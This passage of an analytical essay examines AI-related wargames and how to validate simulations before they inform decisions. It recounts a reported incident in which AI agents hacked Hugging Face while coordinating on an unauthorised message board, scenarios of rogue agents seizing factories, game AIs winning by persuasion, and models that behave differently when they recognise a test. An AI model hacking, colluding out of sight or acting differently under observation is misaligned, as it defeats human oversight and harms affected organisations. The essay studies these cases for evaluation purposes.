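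These results are weak evidence that only Washington can stop an AI race, because each version was played only once and the AI's goals were drawn at random, so they may have differed too. The second session also started only about nine months before superintelligence, and another person involved thought China could have bargained harder and earlier. The AIs won largely by persuasion, advising everyone who mattered and exploiting the quarrels between them. The player wasn't sure that real AI systems would be so persuasive, and if they aren't, the second result loses much of its support. Running both versions several times with the same AI goals would show how much the outcome depended on which government wanted the pause.

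### RAND's exercises

*"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has run hundreds of short simulations of crises driven by advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, though experts dispute the definition. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency.

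In each run, eleven to fourteen people spent two hours playing the president's senior security advisers. They learned that unknown attackers had launched a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities, and that 26 people had died in Los Angeles. After they discussed a response, the game jumped ahead a week. The attackers turned out to be AI agents that no one controlled, which were spreading worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The players then advised the president again.

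The players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. They wanted to move quickly to deter China around Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted its immediate help to lock down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. The United States could hardly do both at once. They therefore wanted a faster way to trace AI-enabled attacks, backups for critical infrastructure, and a channel to Beijing set up in advance. In two runs, they also discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether citizens should destroy machines that might be dangerous.

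Nobody played the attacker, and the second turn came regardless of what the players had advised in the first, so the exercise can't show that any response would work. The players were also almost bound to want to know who had attacked, because the designers had withheld that information. The conflict between the two responses is the more useful finding, and a reader can check the reasoning behind it without trusting the game.

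*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report in the same series, describes a scenario called Two Moonshots. It found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond to AGI, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever built it first wanted more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

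### Influence on real decisions

It is hard to find evidence that any of these games changed a real decision. RAND did reach people who make such decisions. Of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them senior, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The report names capabilities that the government might build but no decision that anyone made because of the exercise. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave studying the effect of Intelligence Rising on its players to later work.

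If Washington sets up a team to trace AI-enabled attacks, that would be weak evidence that RAND's exercise influenced the decision, because many people have asked for something similar without running a game. A memo from an official who changed a recommendation after playing, like George Ball's citation of SIGMA in 1964, would be stronger evidence. It would still not show that the game's conclusions were right.

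### An exercise on a real incident

The Long Game Project's exercise is unusual because it starts from a real event, the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, according to Redwood Research.

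The exercise, as Epstein describes it, has seven roles: an AI lab, its rivals, the platform that was attacked, a regulator, investigators, sceptics, and the successors to the AI agents involved. Each turn stands for a month. The games differ in what the actors accept as proof of the agents' intentions. Under one standard, the agents' written reasoning is enough; under another, only their behaviour counts; and under a third, their reasoning counts if a second source supports it.

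In the exercise, the lab sometimes lets outside investigators examine a phase of the incident that it had kept in-house. The actors always adopt a condition on releasing future agents. The investigators usually admit that their case has the same weakness as the sceptics', which is that an AI's written reasoning may not show why it acted. The next generation of agents often takes up its predecessors' work.

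The new agents in that last finding resumed the work because a fixed script made them try and the dice rolls allowed it, so the finding is not evidence of what real AI agents would do. How often they resumed it depended mainly on the scriptwriter's estimate of the odds and on luck, and it also changed with the referee.

The point about written reasoning is different because it is true or false whatever happens in the game, and researchers can test it directly on real models. The game shows how a dispute might develop among people who can't settle the question, which seems a good reason to play it. The published games include only part of that dispute, because the scripted actors couldn't respond to each other's arguments or to a ruling.

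### Models in the roles of their own developers

In a small open-source project from 2026, language models play the companies that made them. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and a DeepSeek model plays DeepSeek. The companies compete for computing power, money and influence. Each turn is a year, in which a company chooses up to two actions from a list of seven. The companies can also send each other short messages.

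Panels of Claude, GPT and Gemini check the moves and score how well each company behaved and how well the world is doing. The developers ran dozens of games, each three years long. More communication was associated with better scores for the world. DeepSeek's model repeatedly became more open and democratic than its assigned values suggested, and Claude's company improved most relative to its starting point.

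These results are not reliable forecasts about the companies. The developers took many starting values from language models and adjusted some by hand, and they found that the weights in the scoring formula heavily influenced which strategies the models chose. In the current version, players always tell the truth about their actions, which removes the main reason to distrust a rival's messages. The scoring panels include three of the four competing models or their close relatives, but not DeepSeek's. Claude may have earned its score, but that would be easier to believe if the panels included no competitors. The developers call the project a proof of concept and say that firmer conclusions need more and longer runs.

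### Why a naval campaign is easier to check

The Naval War College's games of a war with Japan were also about something that had not yet happened, but the college could calculate the effect of gunfire from known guns and armour, and both navies had fought before. Nobody has comparable data on how quickly a rogue AI spreads or how well it persuades a minister. The Hugging Face incident is one real case, with transcripts, and designers should use it to correct their assumptions about how agents coordinate. But one case can't show what is typical, and this one involved an attack on a single company, not the world's infrastructure.

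RAND's players faced a cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents a year before the real incident. RAND shouldn't get credit for a warning, because the designers wrote the attack into the scenario, so play did not reveal it, and the two attacks are only loosely similar. A fair test would be whether the players' conclusions, such as the central importance of knowing who attacked, hold up in the investigation of the real incident.

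AI also changes faster than fleets did. RAND sets its exercises 12 to 18 months ahead but tells players to assume that technology and vulnerabilities will be much as they are today, unless the scenario says otherwise. This keeps a two-hour game manageable, but an official who reads the results a year later has to work out which of them depended on what AI could do in early 2025. The Robot Insurgency scenario was set in late 2025 and early 2026, which has already passed. The games in the Intelligence Rising study began more than two years before the release of ChatGPT and ended almost two years after it, so players in the earliest and latest games probably had very different ideas of AI's abilities.

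Most of the designers also hold strong views about the danger. Intelligence Rising exists partly to make people take it seriously. Smith and colleagues write that they chose to "lean into" the risk of losing control because people often describe it as very large. Donors to their work include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have both long funded work on AI risk, though RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings. None of this implies bad faith, since people who think a danger is real are the most likely to build a game about it. The navy was just as sure that it would fight Japan, but Newport's faculty varied Japan's strengths from year to year so that students couldn't simply learn the staff's opinion. Robot Insurgency could similarly be run in versions where the "rogue AI" turns out to be a state's weapon in disguise, or where the agents stop working after three days.

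Published scenarios create a further problem when the players are AI models. A model playing Napoleon can draw on accounts of real events, but the training text available to a model playing a rogue AI consists of forecasts, novels and reports on earlier exercises, which show mainly what people have imagined. If a thousand games between models end as *AI 2027* does, that may be because the scenario was in their training text, so the resemblance would not be independent evidence for it.

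Models may also play AI systems oddly because of how developers trained them. A model trained to be helpful might make its rogue AI too ready to compromise, while one that follows the conventions of fiction might make it a villain. A model that recognises it is being tested could shift its behaviour in either direction. Whether a model seizes power or refuses to while playing an AI therefore doesn't reveal what it would do outside the game.

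Rivalry between developers is a concern even when a model only referees. Epstein's exercise is about an incident involving OpenAI, and the four models on his panel came from its competitors Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. There is no sign that this affected the rulings, but the experiment wasn't designed to detect it. A simple test would be to submit the same actions again with the companies' names swapped. If the lab's chances improve when it is called Google, the name is affecting the rulings.

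### Preparation instead of prediction

Designers can answer much of this by saying that their games are for preparation, which is useful even if nobody can say when a crisis will come. Smith and colleagues argue for preparation explicitly. They think the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to handle mainly through laws passed in advance, so policy will probably develop through crises, and officials can at least work out beforehand what they would need in one.

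The argument works for some claims. If players discover that nobody in the room knows how to reach the companies that operate a city's delivery robots, it doesn't matter whether the scenario was likely, because someone can check the gap afterwards. The argument also works for steps that help in almost any version of the crisis. RAND's players named several, including stronger cyber defences for infrastructure and military communications.

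| Claim based on a game | Does preparation justify it? | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The government lacks a plan or a contact | Yes | A check of existing plans and contacts |
| Officials who have played will respond better | Partly | A comparison with officials who haven't |
| A particular response would stop a rogue AI | No | Technical tests outside the game |
| This danger should get money before another | No | Estimates of likelihood, damage and cost |
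| A race without an agreement ends in disaster | No | Evidence that doesn't rest on the game's own rules |

The defence most often fails when the task is to set priorities. Suppose the government can afford only one of two programmes, one that would halve the damage from an attack by a rogue AI and one that would halve the damage from an attack by a foreign state. If the two attacks would be equally destructive but the state's is five times as likely, the second programme prevents five times as much harm on average. An exercise that opens with the attack doesn't help the government estimate those odds. The players in Two Moonshots also had to make predictions, because their advice depended on how much time they thought was left.

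Preparing for the wrong event can also tie up resources. In 1991, commanders set aside aircraft for far more wounded than they had. Drills can teach bad habits too. In every run of Robot Insurgency, the attacker turned out to be an AI. An official who remembers that might suspect an AI too early in a real crisis and ask Beijing for help when Beijing was behind the attack. Designers could easily change the culprit between runs.

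RAND plans further runs in which players may be able to trace the attack quickly, or in which infrastructure has better protection. If groups that can trace the attack make different decisions from groups that can't, that will be reasonable evidence that officials would use a tracing capability, but engineers would have to determine whether one can be built.

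## How to validate a simulation before it informs a decision

Engineers can test a tool for tracing AI-enabled attacks without running a wargame. For many other questions, the simulation is the main evidence, so someone has to test the simulation itself. The right tests depend on how the staff plans to use the results. A simulation that produces nine silly ideas and one good one is worth running if the staff wants ideas about how Red might close a port, but it could do real harm if the staff uses it to estimate how likely each attack is.

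### Verification, validation and accreditation

The US defence department's rules also start from the intended use. The current instruction (DoD, 2024) sets out three steps for models and simulations that support the department's decisions. Verification checks that a simulation matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately it represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". Accreditation officially certifies that it is acceptable for a specific purpose. The statement of intended use must cover the class of problems, how staff will apply the simulation (for example, with human players or in many random runs) and the kind of output it will produce.

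Suppose a staff wants an AI player to act as Red in a blockade game. Verification would check that the player receives Red's orders and not Blue's, and that the program records a blockade when the player orders one. Validation would compare the player's decisions with evidence about how the real Red decides. An official might then accredit the player for finding gaps in a convoy plan, but the staff would need a separate accreditation to use it for estimating how often Red would blockade.

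Verification can be hard because a language model's behaviour can depend on details that nobody wrote down or that a reader misses. Downes (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, rebuilt a published simulation in which AI agents have to agree on a name for something. The original paper mentions that the model is told to answer as an outside observer, not as a player. Leaving out that instruction raised the share of runs that settled on the agents' individual favourite from 35 to 100 per cent. Downes also reviewed 28 published simulations with AI agents and found that in 77 per cent of them, a reader could not determine how the program built its prompts and interpreted the answers.

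Under the instruction, the effort should match the importance and risk of the decision. The record must identify the version tested, the sources and dates of the data, the known limitations, and who approved the use. The instruction has no special rule for language models, but the requirement to name the version implies that the validation should be reconsidered when a vendor updates the model.

The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign "forces and capabilities" accurately. It is less clear who would validate an AI player's portrayal of a foreign leader, since a leader's judgement isn't obviously a force or a capability.

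It is also unclear which wargames the instruction covers. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review by the US government's auditor, treats wargames as distinct from modelling and simulation because they focus on human decisions. The instruction may therefore not cover a game between people, but it plausibly covers one in which software replaces them.

### What the auditors found

The department has no single quality standard for wargames and no office that oversees them all. GAO found ten quality frameworks in use, with 13 principles in common. Officials said that games are vulnerable to bias in the sponsor's favour, and one command suspected that an aerospace contractor had used a game to suggest buying systems it sold. Officials from several organisations preferred government-developed software because they can see how it works, and they advised caution with proprietary systems. Their advice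 was about conventional wargaming software, but it applies at least as well to a commercial language model.

Poor record-keeping may be the most serious obstacle to validation. The department set up a wargame repository after a 2015 order, but most sponsors did not have to contribute to it, and several officials who ran wargames had never heard of it. Other records were in separate systems that were not regularly linked. Analysts need the reports from past games to compare them with later events, as Brown and Paxson did for a whole series of RAND games.

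GAO made ten recommendations, and the department agreed with all of them. GAO has since closed three, which concern training and qualifications in the Navy, the Air Force and the Space Force. The other seven remain open, including those on sharing data and on assessing who runs the department's games. As of December 2025, the department had given GAO no update on any of them.

### Expert review

The quickest test is to show the output to people who know the subject. They can catch factual errors, such as an admiral giving orders to ships the country doesn't own or a parliament voting on a day it doesn't sit. They are less useful when they share the simulation's mistake, as Iran specialists probably would have about the mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

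Language models are also very good at sounding right. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who took it as a sign that a simulation was valid when people could not tell the model's answers from human ones. If officers cannot tell a model's order from a real one, the model has matched how officers write, which is weak evidence that it would make the decisions they would.

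A staff can make expert review harder to pass by asking the experts to write down what they expect before they see the output. This at least prevents them from reading a result and then deciding they had expected it all along.

### Hindcasts and leaked outcomes

In a hindcast, the staff runs the simulation on a past event and compares the result with what happened. If the simulation gives probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

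A backtest can mislead because the language model's training data may include the outcome. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that even slight leakage has a large effect on the score. Suppose an event happened, and a model without leaked information would have given it a 40 per cent chance, for a squared error of 0.36. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70 per cent, the squared error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

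Leakage inflates hindcast scores most when the outcome surprised people at the time and the training text covered it well. Famous crises meet both conditions, so the events a staff would most like to use are among the least suitable.

Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training ended. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions whose answers came after training. No model could have seen an answer, but four failed the check because they did better on the older questions. Models legitimately know more about the months close to the end of their training, which produces the same pattern as leakage. The paper proves that no number of scores is enough, on its own, to distinguish leakage from this legitimate knowledge.

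Researchers can use a reference from outside the test to check for leakage, which occurs when a model has already seen the outcomes it is asked to predict. If the training cutoff is known, they can look for a sudden jump in error at that date, since accuracy should decline gradually without leakage. They can also compare the model with a second one that has not seen the outcomes. With these methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the dates they tested in five models that the usual check would have flagged as suspect. Both methods need many dated questions, though, and a staff that wants to test a wargame may have only three or four suitable crises.

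Leakage also gets in through web searches. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested 393 forecasting questions with known answers, restricting Google results to pages from before each question opened. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41 per cent, at least one page revealed the answer. One question asked whether North Korea would launch an intercontinental missile before 2024. The search returned a 2016 article with a list of related stories beside it, one of which reported a launch in December 2023.

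El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 of the questions with an exposed answer. With clean documents it scored 0.242 (lower is better), hardly better than always saying 50 per cent. With documents that leaked strong evidence or the answer, it scored 0.108. They recommend using copies of the web saved at the time.

Telling the model to forget what happened next doesn't solve the problem, because models can't reliably judge whether something they know dates from before or after a given day, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026). Training a model only on old text is more thorough. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve small models with strict yearly cutoffs, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) goes back much further. In principle, a model that has read nothing written after 1913 could play the Russian staff in 1914 without knowing about Tannenberg. But keeping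 later text out is difficult. The 1913 paper mentions another historical model, with a cutoff of 1930, that showed knowledge of who was president in 1936. Good play by a small historical model also wouldn't validate the much larger one a staff wants to use.

The best available hindcast for a current model uses a crisis that began after the model's training ended, and gives it only documents from before the crisis. A model trained on text up to the end of 2025 could play Iran in the spring of 2026. If it closed the Strait of Hormuz selectively, with drones and missiles, as Iran did, the result would be impressive. But a single crisis has only one outcome, so it can't show whether a simulation that gave that outcome a 30 per cent chance was better or worse than one that gave it 90.

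### Changing what shouldn't matter, and what should

Staff can test a simulation without any facts about the world by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the language, and running the game again. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, models advised a nuclear power on the last move of a contest with an opponent that had no nuclear weapons. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. In another version, where its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of English runs. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English, which it was presumably doing anyway, raised that to 93 per cent.

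A planner who had run only one of these versions would not have known how fragile the figure was. Passing the test means much less than failing it. Five other models in the same study launched in nearly every run, whatever the language, but that consistency is no reason to think a real government would do the same.

Changing the model works in a similar way, but it can't expose an error that all the models share.

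A change of objective, by contrast, ought to alter the result, as it did in League and Dawson's games. If a conclusion depends on what Red wants, the staff needs outside evidence about the real government's aims. The staff should decide before the runs which changes ought to alter the result, because afterwards almost any pattern can seem reasonable.

A model's answers shouldn't depend on whether it knows it is being tested, but a single sentence about a test made all 20 models in Chupilkin's study less willing to go to war. Chupilkin recommends that auditors compare obvious tests with less obvious ones. They should also record the average answer, how answers change when the facts change, and the exact model used. A wargaming staff could compare a model's answers in a game with its answers to ordinary staff paperwork. This check can expose a problem but can't rule one out, because a model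 whose answers agree may have recognised both as tests.

### Scoring forecasts after the event

Forecasts of future events avoid leakage, because nobody has written about the outcomes yet. They can be scored as in forecasting contests, by comparing forecasters on the same questions. A raw score means little on its own, as Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, because a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise is unimpressive.

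AI systems have improved quickly on that measure. The forecasting site Metaculus compares teams of the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce. They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots did worse than the team of the best ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points.

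Other comparisons gave similar results. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accuracy. The institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows bots in first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August in the summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. AFP reported that AI systems finished first and second.

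A model that forecasts well may not be a reliable Red, because the two tasks differ. The leading system on ForecastBench breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models, whereas an AI player reads a scenario and chooses a move in character. The same model could put the chance of a blockade at 10 per cent when asked for a forecast, and then order one in every game when it plays Red. Comparing its forecasts with its moves is an easy check, and a large gap would need explaining.

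Forecasting contests also use questions about events that will be observable within months, while wargames are usually used to explore what Red would do if Blue took a particular action. Blue never takes most of the actions a staff considers, so nobody can score forecasts of how Red would have responded to them.

A staff can still score the simulation's forecasts against actual events. It would record the simulation's probabilities in advance and put the same questions to a few analysts and an ordinary forecasting bot. If the bot is as accurate as the simulation, the simulation did not improve the forecasts, although it may have been useful in other ways.

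Such a test takes a long time. If the true chance of escalation in each of a series of crises is 70 per cent, and the simulation correctly forecasts 70 per cent each time, its Brier score will average 0.21, against 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50 per cent. Scores vary so much by chance from one crisis to the next that the staff would need about 84 crises before the difference reached two standard errors. Governments that face small incidents at sea every week could collect that many cases, but no government could do so for invasions, let alone nuclear crises.

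### Matched human games and statistical correction

Data from human wargames is easier to get than data from wars, and it gives direct evidence of how people choose. Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to use this evidence when a model takes the place of people.

The informal, or heuristic, way to validate a simulation is to show that the model resembles people in one setting and then trust it in related ones. One study used language models to repeat 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. A model that finds an effect nearly everywhere will agree with most published findings, even if it is not a good guide to which effects exist.

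Good average accuracy isn't enough either, because small errors can be correlated with the variable under study. A model might predict officers' choices with very little overall error but slightly overrate the aggression of naval officers and slightly underrate everyone else's. It would then give the wrong answer about whether naval experience makes people aggressive. In a simulated example that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model's labels were 90 per cent accurate, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals based on them contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

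A model can replace people without correction only if its training data does not include the scenarios and its errors do not change the result being measured. The second condition is nearly impossible to show without the human data the model was supposed to replace.

The alternative is statistical calibration, in which people and the model face some of the same settings and the researcher uses the gap between them to correct the rest. A simple version of the correction is:

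corrected estimate = AI share in the large set − (AI share in matched settings − human share in matched settings)

Suppose Red blockades a port in 80 per cent of 1,000 AI runs spread over many versions of a crisis. Human teams and the AI then each play the same 40 versions, drawn from that pool. The AI blockades in 32 of them (80 per cent) and the human teams in 20 (50 per cent). Subtracting this 30-point difference from the 80 per cent found in the 1,000 runs gives a corrected estimate of 50 per cent.

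The human games gave that figure on their own, so the AI runs could only help by making it more precise. Whether they did depends on how often the AI and the human teams made the same choice in the same version. Suppose they differed in 18 of the 40 versions, or 45 per cent, with only the AI blockading in 15 and only the humans in three. The variance of the difference between them is then 0.45 − 0.30², or 0.36. The standard error of the corrected estimate is √(0.36 ÷ 40 + 0.16 ÷ 1,000), about 9.6 percentage points, and nearly all of it comes from the 40 matched versions. The human games alone have a standard error of √(0.25 ÷ 40), or 7.9 points, so adding the thousand AI runs made the estimate slightly less precise.

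Hullman and colleagues describe a refinement that gives the AI data less weight when those data are less informative. With the right weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one based on the human data alone. In this example the best weight is about 0.15, which lowers the standard error from 7.9 points to 7.8, a smaller improvement than one more human game would have given.

The AI runs become useful when they tend to produce blockades in the same versions as the human games, even if the AI blockades too often overall. Because the AI averages 80 per cent and the humans 50, their results must differ in at least 30 per cent of versions. At that minimum, the AI would have blockaded every time the humans did, and sometimes when they didn't. The standard error at the best weight would then be 6.9 points, and the thousand runs would have reduced it as much as about 13 extra human games would.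 That could save considerable time, since each human game may occupy a room full of officers for days.

Adding model predictions to human data has so far produced modest gains. One study that Hullman and colleagues cite added 100,000 model predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, and got the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. Another gained up to 14 per cent. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human data to measure the model's bias would be just as happy with the human data alone, and a wargaming staff often will be.

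The correction also has limits that more data won't remove. The AI runs and the matched games have to come from the same pool of settings, so 40 games about blockades can't correct a thousand runs about a coup. The result describes people like those who played, so if colonels played Red's cabinet, the corrected 50 per cent estimates what colonels do in a game. A single percentage can also hide a difference in how varied the models' and people's behaviour is. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares models with people in a game about an AI race, therefore reports the range of behaviour alongside the averages, and checks that the play is valid before interpreting it as strategy.

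For exploration, Hullman and colleagues discuss the less demanding approach of simulating first and then testing the promising results on people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats simulated societies as a way to generate hypotheses and try out studies in advance, not as a substitute for field experiments.

### A short safety case

Suppose a staff wants to use AI-driven games to look for weaknesses in a plan to supply an island. An AI plays Red, and a combat model determines the outcome of the fighting. This purpose is narrow enough that the kind of safety case Matlin asks for can fit on a page.

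The main evidence could come from old plans. The staff collects plans that together contain 20 serious weaknesses that exercises or operations later exposed, using only unpublished plans so that the model can't have been trained on accounts of them. It then counts how many of the weaknesses the games reveal. If the games reveal 18, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 68 to 99 per cent. A few officers should review the same plans for the same number of hours without the system. If the officers also find 18, the games may not be worth running.

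| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The games find serious weaknesses in supply plans that officers reading the plan would miss. They do not show that a plan is sound or how likely it is to fail. |
| Evidence | The system found 18 of 20 known weaknesses in old plans, and officers without it found 11. Red's player cannot see Blue's orders. Someone outside the game checks every reported weakness before the staff acts on it. |
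| Known gaps | The old plans contain only weaknesses that somebody eventually noticed. Red may never think of an unusual attack, such as frightening the shipping insurers. Nobody has validated the model as a portrait of Red's leaders. |
| Stopping conditions | The vendor changes the model. Blue's orders reach Red's player. A briefing quotes the share of failed runs as the odds of failure. An exercise exposes a serious weakness that the games missed. |

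DoD is the source of the requirements to state the use, record the version, list the limitations and name the official who approved it. The independent board that Downes-Martin and colleagues proposed could review this page too. The test on old plans, the comparison with unaided officers and the stopping conditions are inferences from the failures described above, and the numbers are invented.

A simulation can expose a real weakness in a plan even if its AI player imitates Red fairly poorly. If the AI attacks an island's only fuel pier for a foolish reason, the pier is still a weakness. But if the AI finds no weaknesses, the plan may still have some, because a poor imitation of Red can miss attacks that the real Red would make.

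### Evidence for each use

Using a simulation to compare options takes more evidence than using it to find weaknesses, because its errors must affect each option about equally. Human games can check this, but it takes many of them. If about half of all games succeed and separate teams play each option, a 15-point difference in success rates reaches two standard errors only after about 90 games per option. A staff that can't run that many should report the comparison as a lead to follow up.

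In the table, "inferred" means that the requirement follows from the evidence, but no named source sets it as a rule. The DoD instruction requires documentation and an approved purpose for every row, with more effort for riskier decisions.

| Use | Evidence it needs | Where the requirement comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | A person judges each idea on its merits, and nobody treats its frequency as a likelihood | *Agentic Large Language Models* and Hullman and colleagues support this use; the ban on frequencies is inferred |
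| Finding weaknesses | A check of each weakness outside the simulation, and a test on plans with known weaknesses | Inferred |
| Comparing options | The same ranking under different models, wordings and plausible objectives | Inferred, partly from League and Dawson |
| | The same ranking in obvious and less obvious tests | Chupilkin, for safety tests in general |
| | Human games of each option, if the decision rests on the size of the difference | Inferred from the conditions in Hullman and colleagues |
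| Estimating how often human players would choose an action | Matched human games from the same pool of settings, with a statistical correction | Hullman and colleagues |
| Estimating how likely a real event is | Hindcasts with an outside check for leakage | Zhang and Stadie |
| | Scored forecasts of many comparable events, set against other forecasters on the same questions | Inferred from forecasting contests |
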